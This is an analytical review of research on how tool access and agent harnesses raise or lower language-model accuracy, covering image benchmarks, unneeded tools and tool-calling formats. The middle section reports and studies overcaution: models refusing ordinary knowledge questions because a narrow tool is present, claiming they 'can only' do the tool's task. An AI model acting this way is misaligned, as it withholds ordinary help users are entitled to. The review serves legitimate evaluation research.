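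The strongest evidence that the interface matters comes from questions about images. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several harnesses on 22 benchmarks, whose tasks include counting objects, identifying things by searching the web, spotting small details and judging distances. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | No tools | OctoTools | Visual Sketchpad | Codex | OpenVLHarness |
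|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.3 | 36.8 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 50.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.8 | – | 45.5 | 43.8 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.3 | – | – | – | 70.2 |

Three existing harnesses lowered the average score of every model tried in them, while the new harness raised it by about 10 to 13 points. Zhou and colleagues ran each Qwen model three times in most of the harnesses. Run-to-run noise can't explain the contrast for these models, because their averages without tools and in the new harness varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs. The GPT-6 models were run only once.

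The harnesses differ in much more than their interface, however. OpenVLHarness offers nine tools, including web search, image search, an object finder, a depth estimator and a coding assistant. It was the only harness in the comparison with web search, and six of the 22 benchmarks depend on finding outside information. On the other 16, the average for Qwen3-VL-8B still rises from 41.3 to 50.0 in OpenVLHarness, while it falls to 37.7 in OctoTools and 36.6 in Visual Sketchpad. Search therefore accounts for only part of OpenVLHarness's advantage.

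OctoTools breaks a question into steps that a planner, an executor and a verifier handle in turn. In this test its only tool was a general problem solver that ran on the same Qwen model, so it added a procedure but no new ability or information. Visual Sketchpad did have outside tools. It prompts the model to write Python code that finds objects, estimates depth or draws on the image.

Zhou and colleagues switched off web search in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-6 Luna ran code in Codex on only 0.4% of the questions, so wrong results from code cannot account for its 2-point loss. With the Qwen models, Codex could evaluate only simple expressions because its protected environment failed to start properly. These scores show how a model performs under a coding agent's instructions and procedure, but they are weak evidence about the value of running code on images.

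The same harness could help on one task and hurt on another. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can work out the layout of a scene from a few views, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 28.4 to 39.7 in OctoTools and 41.4 in Visual Sketchpad. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, its score fell from 83.2 to 73.3 in OctoTools and 71.7 in Visual Sketchpad. In OpenVLHarness, it scored 55.5 on MindCube and stayed at 83.2 on V*.

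### Changing only the presentation

Zhou and colleagues also tested the interface more cleanly by building up their own harness one part at a time while keeping the model, the nine tools and the questions the same. They used at most 500 questions from each benchmark. In the most basic version, the model received short tool definitions and raw results, such as long lists of numbers describing an object's outline. The next version gave it full definitions and turned the results into short summaries and labelled images. Further versions let the model reuse earlier results.

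On six benchmarks of general image questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 58.0 without tools and 52.4 with the basic version of the harness. Full tool definitions and readable results raised the score to 56.1, and the complete harness raised it to 59.8. The same tools thus lowered the score by 5.6 points or raised it by 1.8, depending on how the harness described them and handled their results. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B lost less than a point with the basic version, so the poor interface hurt the stronger model less.

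Even the basic version helped on other tasks. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall average from 37.1 to 40.8, mainly because the object finder improved counting and locating, where the model's scores without tools were too low to fall much. On FSCD-147, which requires a box around every instance of an object in a crowded picture, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.8 without tools and 23.5 with the full harness.

### Benchmarks that still fall

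The complete harness lowers a few scores, most clearly on FREAK-VQA, a test of whether models describe image details that are not there. Qwen3-VL-8B drops from 44.7 to 37.1 on that test, far more than the variation between runs. The same model also loses 1 point on ERQA, a test of reasoning for robots, but repeated runs differ by about that much. Qwen3-VL-32B loses about half a point or less on two spatial benchmarks, and GPT-5 loses 1 point on ERQA.

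Changing the harness can reduce some of these losses. An automated search for better instructions, tool definitions and result formats raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ERQA by 4.1 points without retraining the model or adding tools. On FREAK-VQA, a similar search lowered the score by 1 point, while new tools made for the task raised it by 4.5. If that gain holds on the full test, the model would still score about 3 points lower than it does without tools.

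### Harm at low reasoning effort

GPT-6 Luna has a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. Zhou and colleagues ran it at five levels of effort on all 22 benchmarks, with these average scores:

| Reasoning effort | No tools | Codex | Visual Sketchpad | OpenVLHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44.3 | 36.9 | 44.7 | 49.9 |
| Medium | 45.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 56.5 |
| High | 46.7 | 45.5 | 46.9 | 58.2 |
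| Extra high | 47.3 | 46.6 | 47.8 | 58.6 |
| Maximum | 48.0 | 48.6 | 48.8 | 60.1 |

Luna scored 7.4 points lower with Codex at low effort. The loss disappeared at maximum effort, although each figure comes from a single run and differences of less than a point mean little.

The effect of OpenVLHarness, the best harness, also depended on effort. At low effort, it raised the average by 5.6 points but lowered the score on 8 of the 22 benchmarks, including ERQA (from 59.5 to 49.5) and V* (from 88.0 to 79.6). At medium effort, it lowered none of the 22 scores. A developer who tests an agent at high effort and then deploys it with the same tool and harness at lower effort could therefore see a gain become a loss on some tasks.

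### Do stronger models still lose?

Company figures show that recent models score higher on hard questions when they have tools. The table gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions. The trade publication R&D World (2026) compiled the figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from company documents. The other three come from an Anthropic table reproduced by the software company Vellum.

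| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |

The gain from tools mostly shrinks as the no-tool score rises, partly because stronger models have fewer wrong answers for a tool to correct. But the gain also shrinks as a share of the questions missed without tools, from 18% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Fable 5.1. Searching or computing may be little use on the questions that stronger models still miss. The two companies ran their own tests, so small differences between their models may reflect different setups.

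These averages don't show how many correct answers were lost when tools were added, and the test contains few questions that the models find easy. Zhou and colleagues counted the changes question by question. In OpenVLHarness, which had 23,700 questions, GPT-6 Astra used tools to correct 2,336 answers but got 700 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Those 700 were about 4% of the questions it had answered correctly without tools. The share was about 7% for GPT-6 Sol, 9% for GPT-6 Luna and 16% for both Qwen models.

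Some of these errors happen by chance, and such errors are probably also rarer in stronger models, so the rate of harm is lower than these shares. Astra's average score rose on all 22 benchmarks. Strong models can still score lower in an unsuitable harness, as GPT-5.2 did with the interpreter and GPT-6 Luna in Codex at every effort setting below the maximum.

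## Can a tool lower the score without being called?

GPT-6 Luna scored lower in Codex even though it almost never ran code. The instructions that a coding agent adds to the context may have caused the loss. Paturi and colleagues isolated the effect of a tool's presence by testing models on easy questions and changing only whether a tool was available. Their six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly with no tool and 63.5% with an unneeded tool available. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at least 89% of the loss occurred in runs where the model never called the tool.

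### The test

The test has 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten domains, and one tool per domain. Each pair has a tool question, which needs the domain's tool, and a knowledge question on the same subject, which the model can answer from memory and the tool isn't designed to answer.

| Tool | Tool question | Knowledge question |
|---|---|---|
| Definite integration | Evaluate the integral of x² from 0 to 2 | Find the indefinite integral of x² |
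| Astronomical data lookup | Current distance from Earth to Mars | Which planet is closest to the Sun? |
| Place data lookup | Current population of Nagpur | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Species data lookup | Conservation status of the Javan rhinoceros | Are dolphins mammals or fish? |
| Unit conversion | Convert 5 miles to kilometres | How many metres are in one kilometre? |

Each model answered questions in four conditions. It answered the tool question with the tool available. It answered the knowledge question with no tool, with the tool available, and with the tool available right after using it on the tool question in the same conversation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each condition. The last column gives the percentage of runs in which the model called the tool on a knowledge question without having called it earlier in the conversation.

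| Model | Knowledge question, no tool | Knowledge question, tool available | Knowledge question, after an earlier call | Tool question | Runs with an unneeded call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 39.0 | 78.8 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 98.6 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 95.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 84.6 | 2.4 |
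| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 86.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 65.2 | 35.0 | 76.0 |

Two models' scores hardly changed when the tool became available. GPT-OSS 20B lost 14 correct answers and gained 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grok 4.1 Fast lost none and gained 2, although it called the tool in 16% of runs, so an unnecessary call doesn't always make an answer wrong. General ability doesn't predict the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost about a third of its correct answers, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B hardly changed.

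### How much of the loss occurs without a call

At least 68.2 points of Flash-Lite's 76.0-point loss must come from runs in which it did not call the tool. It called the tool in 7.8% of runs, and each of those runs can at worst turn one correct answer into a wrong one, so together they can account for at most 7.8 points. These limits are based on the totals that Paturi and colleagues report, because they do not give separate scores for runs with and without a call.

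By the same subtraction, runs without a call account for at least 20.8 of the 40.2 points that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost and at least 8.2 of the 34.2 that Pro lost. The true figures are probably higher, because the subtraction assumes that every call led to the loss of a correct answer. Across all six models, at least 489 of the 1,056 lost answers were in runs without a call.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the subtraction can't show whether any of the loss came from runs without a call. The model lost 56.8 points and called the tool in 76% of runs, so runs with a call could account for the entire loss. The other 24% of runs can account for at most 24 points, so at least 32.8 points were lost in runs with a call. The calls may not have caused even that part of the loss. The tool's definition was in the context during those runs too, and the model may have called the tool, received nothing useful and then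 declined to answer for the same reason that Flash-Lite did.

Llama's other scores suggest an additional problem. It called the tool on every tool question but answered only 35% of them correctly, so it often failed after making the right call. The format in which Llama receives tools may contribute. Meta's prompting guide for these models, *Llama 3.1*, gives an example prompt that asks for a function call and repeats the request after the tool has returned its result. In *Improve chat template for function calling*, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face reports that the standard template makes Llama models call a tool nearly every time one is available. Paturi and colleagues did not tell the models to use the tool, but a template like this might have added that instruction without their intending it.

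Meta also warns that its 8-billion-parameter Llama model can't reliably hold a conversation while tool definitions are in the context, and advises developers to remove the definitions for ordinary chat. It recommends the 70-billion-parameter size for combining conversation with tools, but a model of that size lost more than half its correct answers in this test.

### A tool mistaken for a limit

Paturi and colleagues propose that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. For example, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. If the extra text had only distracted the model, it would have been more likely to give a wrong answer than to describe a limit on its role. However, Paturi and colleagues do not count how many of the lost answers were such refusals.

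Developers had already seen the same behaviour in older Gemini models. In *Need help understanding function calling mixed with prompts answered without functions*, William_Blackburn describes giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a single tool, for calculating monthly salaries. Asked for a paragraph about San Francisco, the model apologised and wrote that it could "only calculate the monthly salary of an employee". It also refused to define "entangle" until the user told it to ignore the tool. A respondent on Google's forum couldn't reproduce the fault at first and later suspected the programming library. But another thread, *Google Gemini not provides response if tools are given*, reports the fault with a different library and Gemini 1.0 Pro. That model named the US president when it had no tools, but refused once it had a tool for multiplying numbers. A third thread, *The Gemini Pro function calling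 and normal question response do not work simultaneously*, quotes nearly the same refusal.

Forum posts show that this can happen even when the tool is unrelated to the question, as with a multiplication tool and a question about presidents. They can't show how often it happens, because people write them when something has gone wrong.

The differences between domains are harder to interpret. With the tool available, the six models' median score was 37% for indefinite integration and 38% for geography, but 85% for chemistry, 90% for politics and 91% for measurement. Paturi and colleagues observe that losses were largest in the domains where the tool's function was closest to the knowledge question, and they take this as a sign that models treat the function as a boundary on what they can do. Measurement fits this pattern poorly, because a unit converter is very close to the question of how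 many metres are in a kilometre. The converter can even answer that question, although the test's rules exclude knowledge questions that the tool could answer. A model that believed it could only convert units would have no reason to refuse the question. The high measurement score may therefore fit the idea of a boundary, but it does not fit the claim that losses grow as the tool's function gets closer to the question.

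An earlier tool call helped the two models that had lost the most. Flash-Lite rose from 23.4% to 39.0% and Llama from 38.0% to 65.2%. In the salary example, too, the model began to answer general questions after it had calculated one salary. Flash and Pro fell by 3.4 and 2.4 points after an earlier call, and Paturi and colleagues conclude that it makes the limit tighter for models that had lost less. The counts for Flash and Pro are too close to support this. Flash recovered 64 of the answers it had lost and lost 81 that it had kept, and Pro recovered 74 and lost 86. Two runs of the same condition could produce splits like these if a model's answers vary. Chance can't explain the gains for Flash-Lite, which recovered 99 and lost 21, or Llama, which recovered 165 and lost 31.

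### Where the habit might come from

Training may teach models to refuse in this way. Developers want a model to admit that it can't help when a request needs a tool it lacks. The *When2Call* benchmark (2025) contains only questions that require a tool, so any direct answer is made up and "unable to answer" can be the correct choice. *Close the Loop* (2025), which generates artificial training conversations, instructs the simulated assistant to state clearly that it cannot help if none of its functions fits the request. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) describes refusal as the expected behaviour when the only tools are irrelevant. This rule makes sense when a user asks for today's share prices, but a model that applies it too broadly will also decline to name the planet closest to the Sun. The usual irrelevance test would mark that refusal correct because, as Zeng and colleagues explain,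 the test accepts a text reply without a tool call.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, saw such a habit spread to most requests in one test. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a data mix that included public examples of tool use, about 780 of which contained refusal phrases, such as a statement that the assistant's capabilities were "limited to the tools listed". Before this training, the model made a call on all 400 simple requests that needed one. Afterwards it made no call on 374 of them, and in 255 of those cases it denied having access to the tool in its context. When they trained the model on a cleaned mix instead, it made a call on all 400.

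That model refused requests its tool could fulfil, whereas Flash-Lite refused questions that needed no tool. The experiment makes it plausible that training caused Flash-Lite's refusals, but it provides no evidence of what Google's training data contained.

### The clarifying instruction and its cost

Paturi and colleagues repeated the whole test with a four-sentence instruction added to the system message. It tells the model that tools are optional and that having them "does not limit your general knowledge". The model should use a tool only when a question requires the information it provides, and otherwise answer directly and not refuse. The table gives percentages before and after they added the instruction.

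| Model | Knowledge questions correct, tool available | Tool questions correct | Tool questions with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 → 64.4 | 78.8 → 95.8 | 85.8 → 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 → 93.8 | 98.6 → 94.0 | 99.2 → 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 93.4 | 95.4 → 86.8 | 98.2 → 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 → 95.2 | 84.6 → 79.8 | 94.4 → 72.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 → 97.6 | 86.0 → 85.4 | 99.6 → 89.8 |
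| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 → 83.6 | 35.0 → 87.2 | 100.0 → 99.6 |

On knowledge questions, the average over the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Because the instruction made the context longer, this result rules out the explanation that extra text is harmful in itself. It is weaker evidence that the models had misunderstood the tool's scope. The instruction corrects that misunderstanding, but it also explicitly forbids refusal, and a model that refused for some other reason might comply. Testing the four sentences separately would help distinguish these explanations.

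Four of the six models scored lower with the instruction on questions that need the tool. Paturi and colleagues suggest that the instruction discourages useful calls. That could explain why GPT-OSS 20B, which called the tool much less often, lost 4.8 points, but not why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.6 points while calling it as often as before. Flash-Lite and Llama improved both on questions that need the tool and on those that don't. Llama gained 52 points on the questions that need it with almost no change in its calls, so the instruction must have changed what it did after calling the tool.

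Whether a developer should add the instruction depends on the model and the mix of questions. The instruction raises Pro's score by 27.8 points on knowledge questions and lowers it by 8.6 on tool questions. If x is the share of questions that need the tool, Pro's overall score changes by 27.8(1 − x) − 8.6x, so the instruction helps when x is below about 76%. For Flash the threshold is about 88%. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok had almost no lost points to recover, so the instruction mostly lowers their scores.

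These thresholds are rough because the scores on tool questions are less reliable. The grading model received only the question and the final response, so it could check the capital of Australia from its own knowledge but had no tool output to check a live temperature against.

### How far the result reaches

Each question was run only once, which leaves changes of a few points in doubt, but not the losses of 34 to 76 points in the four worst-affected models.

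The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was one of the three Gemini models tested. A bias towards its own family would have raised the Gemini scores, so it is more likely to have hidden some of their loss than to have created it. Paturi and colleagues report no check against human graders, which is a bigger weakness. Much the same team reported such a check in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), where Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a sample of 30 responses, the grader agreed with the human labels 94.4% of the time on questions within the tool's stated scope, and it caught all ten invented answers. This supports the grading by Paturi and colleagues only indirectly, because the grader and the task were different.

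The 500 questions also involve only ten tools, and a model often treats all the questions paired with the same tool alike. In every domain, at least one model answered all 50 knowledge questions correctly with the tool available, while the worst model's score ranged from 0% to 52% across domains. For a claim about tools in general, the effective sample size is therefore closer to ten than to 500. Sethi and colleagues used a similar design with 16 domains and accounted for this clustering by resampling whole domains. Their 95% interval for a rate of 14.1% ran from 8% to 21%, more than twice as wide as it would be if their 688 items were independent. Paturi and colleagues also never gave a model more than one tool at a time, and models could behave differently with a longer list.

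None of the six models is a current frontier model. The forum reports suggest that the problem persisted in Gemini from version 1.0 to 2.5, but two 2025 models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, did not have it. No other group appears to have repeated the test on newer models.

The closest recent evidence comes from *AlphaDiana* (2026), which removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from two agent harnesses and tested Qwen and Kimi models on GPQA-Diamond science questions and AIME 2026 problems. Removing them lowered average accuracy in three of four model-test combinations in the ZeroClaw harness but raised it in three of four in OpenCode. In OpenCode, Kimi attempted each of the 30 AIME problems four times with tools and four times without. It succeeded in 104 of 120 attempts with tools and 116 without. It solved every problem at least once with tools, so it could still solve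 them all, but less consistently. The test removed the descriptions, the instructions and the chance to call the tools together, so any of them could have caused the 12 extra failures.

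## How much accuracy does the calling procedure itself cost?

The procedure of calling a tool can lower a model's accuracy even when the tool returns correct results. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure this effect in three models, which scored 14 to 33 points lower on school arithmetic when they used a calculator. The team attributed most of the drop to the procedure, but the experiment does not fully separate the procedure's effect from the harm of useless results. For one of the models, most of the drop appears with the format alone.

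### A chain of four conditions

The tests were 500 GSM8K arithmetic problems and 357 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. Each problem came in its original version and four others with added sentences that sound relevant but do not help, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic distractors. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. One distractor mentions Marcus, who sold clips to other customers last summer. The scores below are averages over all five versions.

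Each model worked under four main conditions:

- **Plain reasoning:** the model works step by step with no tool.
- **Format only:** the model still has no tool, but the prompt imposes the strict format of function calling.
- **Empty stub:** the model makes calls, but a stub that does nothing replaces the tool.
- **Working tools:** the calls return real results, from a calculator on GSM8K and from search, reading, comparison and calculation functions on HotpotQA.

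The total change in score is the sum of the three steps:

working tools − plain reasoning = (format only − plain reasoning) + (empty stub − format only) + (working tools − empty stub)

Qwen3-4B scored 85.4%, 84.8%, 30.6% and 52.1% on GSM8K under the four conditions. Before rounding, the format lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, calls to the stub lowered it by another 54.2, and the working calculator raised it by 21.4, for a net loss of 33.4 points. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 54.2-point drop as the effect of the calling procedure and the 21.4-point gain as the effect of the tool's computation.

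Three further conditions vary the working-tools setup. One limits the model to a single turn of calls, one makes the tool return the correct final answer, and one removes the distractors.

| Condition | GSM8K: Qwen3-4B | GSM8K: Qwen3-32B | GSM8K: GPT-4.1-mini | HotpotQA: Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA: Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA: GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 87.1 |
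| Format only | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 | 70.9 | 84.0 | 85.7 |
| Empty stub | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 | 56.7 | 82.1 | 84.9 |
| Working tools | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 72.3 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Single turn of calls | 47.7 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 83.2 | 86.2 |
| Tool returns correct answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| Distractors removed | 52.5 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

On GSM8K, all three models lose the most accuracy at the step to the stub. On HotpotQA, the total loss is 0.6 to 2.5 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference on 357 questions is about 2 points, so chance could explain these losses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls more on arithmetic because one wrong step ruins the whole calculation, whereas a model can often recover a short fact from partial evidence or memory.

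The experiment also resembles a test of forced calls more than one of free choice. The models averaged between 1.05 and 1.45 calls per arithmetic problem with the working calculator, and Zhang and colleagues describe requiring a first call in the runs they used to develop a remedy. The losses may therefore be larger than they would be for a model free to ignore the calculator.

### An empty stub is also a broken tool

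The terms in the formula always sum correctly, but they have the intended meaning only if each step changes one thing. The step to the stub changes two things, because the model starts making calls and the calls return nothing useful. The tool agent's prompt, given in the appendix, instructs the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head, so a model that follows this instruction cannot finish the problem when the calculator returns nothing.

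Suppose the useless results lower Qwen3-4B's score by h points. The calling procedure then lowers it by 54.2 − h points, and the calculator's real benefit is 21.4 − h. If a working calculator does no harm, h is at most 21.4, so the procedure lowers the score by 32.8 to 54.2 points. The lower figure is the drop from format only to working tools, which does not involve the stub.

| GSM8K | Format | Calls to the stub | Working results | Total | From format only to working tools |
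|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 | −32.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 | −10.2 |

The calling procedure could lower Qwen3-32B's accuracy by as little as 2.8 points, which is within the noise on 500 problems, or by as much as 27.6 points. The model's format loss of 12.8 points accounts for most of the total. For Qwen3-4B, the procedure lowers accuracy substantially even at the lower limit.

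Zhang and colleagues also took each problem that a model got wrong with working tools and identified the first condition in the chain in which the model failed it. For 59% of Qwen3-4B's errors on GSM8K, this was the stub condition. But the model failed 69% of all problems with the stub, so this method would also assign many errors with other causes to that condition.

In an earlier study, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), a broken calculator gave models wrong results for simple sums, and accuracy fell as much as 47% below the best score without a tool. The stub returned empty results, which are easier to recognise than wrong ones, so this finding does not show how much the stub lowered accuracy.

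A test with different models gives a narrower range for the accuracy lost to the calling procedure. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared plain reasoning to two other setups, one with working tools and one with tools that always answered "no information". The table gives the average accuracy of the six open models in the paper.

| Task | Plain reasoning | Empty tools | Working tools |
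|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | 53 | 44 | 92 |
| Questions about graphs | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Written music | 43 | 42 | 55 |
| Financial tables | 70 | 45 | 53 |
| Competition mathematics | 77 | 65 | 68 |

In mathematics, the models scored on average 12 points lower with empty tools and 10 points lower with working ones. Useless results can therefore explain only about 3 points of the loss, and the rest comes from the tool descriptions, the call format and the limits on calls and tokens. The loss varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 56% to 30% with working tools, while Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B did not lose any accuracy.

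On the financial tables, useless results did more harm. Gemma scored 61% with working tools and 29% with empty ones. Four of the six models kept calling the empty tools until they reached the call limit in 17% to 68% of runs. A test with empty tools can therefore measure a model's failure to stop calling them, which might never happen with working tools.

With the same procedure on the molecule questions, empty tools lowered the average by 9 points, but working tools raised it by 39, because a chemistry program could answer every question directly.

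Useless results may do little harm when a model can finish the task another way. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, asked nine models to find the code that needed changing in software projects. All of them could search and read files, whereas the arithmetic models in the stub condition had no other tool. In a placebo condition, they also had search tools that looked real but returned random code. For most models, the placebo changed accuracy by about 1 point or less, but two small models lost 2.0 and 4.4 points. Both conditions involved calls, so the comparison measures the effect of useless results separately from that of the calling procedure.

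### Reasoning before the call

The prompts that Zhang and colleagues print also differ in where the final answer goes. Both ask for JSON, a common data format, but the plain-reasoning prompt puts the calculation first and has the model copy the final answer from it, while the tool prompt puts the final answer before the explanation. A model writes its text in order, so an explanation that follows the answer can't improve it. Some of the loss with working tools may therefore come from this order and not from the calls.

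*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested how much reasoning before a call matters by giving GPT-4o-mini 100 hard competition problems and varying how it had to submit its answers. The model scored 60% in free text and 10% when it had to submit through a function call, where it wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them. The function only received the answer, so a bad tool result can't explain the drop.

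When GPT-4o-mini reasoned in one turn and submitted in the next, it scored 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write text before its call, scored 88%, compared with 87% in free text. With only 100 problems, differences of a few points mean little, but the fall from 60% to 10% is far too large to be chance. It shows that a forced call can greatly reduce accuracy when it replaces reasoning. A calculator call in the middle of a solution may reduce accuracy less, because the model can still reason after the result arrives.

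Token limits can also lower scores. Haiku fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to fill in a long JSON form while solving the problems. Nearly half of its responses hit the 2,048-token limit. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%, so most of the apparent reasoning loss came from hitting the token limit.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four structured formats on three reasoning tests. Asking for a format usually lowered the scores of open models, even when the software did not enforce it. Qwen3-32B lost 5.8 points on average from the request alone. This makes its format loss in the calculator experiment plausible, but does not explain why it lost 12.8 points there when Qwen3-4B lost only 0.6. In *The Format Tax*, the smaller Qwen3-8B lost slightly more than Qwen3-32B.

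When the open models answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second turn, their accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when prompted to use a format, and some of their scores rose. The losses in accuracy measured on older or open models may therefore not apply to current ones.

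The format of tool calls still affects how often recent models get them right. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared calls written in JSON with calls written as Python code. GPT-5.6 Sol made the right calls on 72.2% of 309 tasks in JSON and 82.8% in Python. GPT-4o's score fell from 81.9% in JSON to 55.0% in Python because it often wrote line breaks incorrectly. These scores count correct calls, so they don't show how many final answers would change.

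### When the tool returns the correct answer

In one of seven conditions, Zhang and colleagues made the tool return the correct final answer whatever the model asked it to calculate. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.7% when it reasoned without a tool.

This evidence that the model uses tool results badly is weaker than it looks, because the tool may not return the result of the calculation it was given. Suppose the model starts on Natalia's problem by calling the tool to compute 48 ÷ 2. The tool returns 72, the total for both months, instead of 24. A model that sensibly treats 72 as the May sales will add 48 and wrongly answer 120.

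The scores fit this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 2.15 calls per problem and scored 76.4% when the added sentences were paraphrases of the facts. On the other versions, it averaged about 1.2 calls and scored between 82.6% and 85.4%. More calls give the model more chances to mistake the final answer for an intermediate result. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the extra calls, because the model's plain-reasoning score on the paraphrased version was about the same as on the other versions with distractors.

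The two Qwen models scored 89.2% and 93.4% in this condition, above their plain-reasoning scores. In about two thirds to three quarters of their errors, the tool had returned the right answer but the model gave a different one. This condition can't measure how often a model would misuse an ordinary calculator.

### The loss without distractors

Zhang and colleagues present the loss as a weakness of tool use when distractors are present. Their detailed scores can be used to check this, because one of the five versions is the original problem. The table gives the plain-reasoning score minus the score with working tools.

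| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, distractors | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.8 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 | 15.5 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.8 | 13.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

On GSM8K, tools lower accuracy at least as much without distractors as with them, so distractors can't be the cause of the loss on arithmetic. Distractors lower plain reasoning scores by 3 to 7 points but change scores with tools by only about 2 points or less, which narrows the gap between the two. On HotpotQA, distractors widen the gap slightly for the Qwen models, but the differences are too small to support a conclusion.

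The loss also occurs on ordinary problems, so the arithmetic result applies more generally, but the size of the loss may not be typical. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B lost only 1.5 points on ordinary GSM8K problems when it had a Python interpreter. The models and tools differ, but Qwen3-4B's 40-point loss with a calculator was probably due in large part to the prompts and harness.

### Capability overlap

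The models scored 21 to 28 points higher on GSM8K with a working calculator than with the stub, but still lower than with plain reasoning. Zhang and colleagues explain this by capability overlap, meaning that the tool mostly helps with problems the model can already solve. Using plain reasoning, the smaller Qwen model also solved about 90% of the problems that it had solved with working tools but not with the stub. The share was 94% for the larger Qwen model and 95% for GPT-4.1-mini.

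The high overlap on GSM8K mainly reflects how easy the test is for these models. Plain reasoning solved 85% to 91% of all the problems, so a random selection would show nearly as much overlap. On HotpotQA, the overlap was 67% for Qwen3-32B and 56% for GPT-4.1-mini, well below their plain-reasoning scores of 84% and 87%. For these two models, the search tools helped disproportionately with questions that plain reasoning missed.

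Repairs and induced errors compare working tools directly with plain reasoning, so measuring them doesn't require the stub. The overall scores and the number of problems a model failed in both conditions are enough to calculate them.

| Model and test | Tasks | Repairs | Induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 2,500 | 117 | 951 |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 2,500 | 69 | 460 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 2,500 | 55 | 408 |
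| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 1,785 | 68 | 112 |
| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 1,785 | 61 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 1,785 | 79 | 90 |

On GSM8K, plain reasoning left 215 to 364 wrong answers for the calculator to repair, and repairing all of them would not have made up for the induced errors. On HotpotQA, repairs and induced errors are nearly equal in number for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the repairs and induced errors are due to chance, and the five versions of a problem are not independent tasks.

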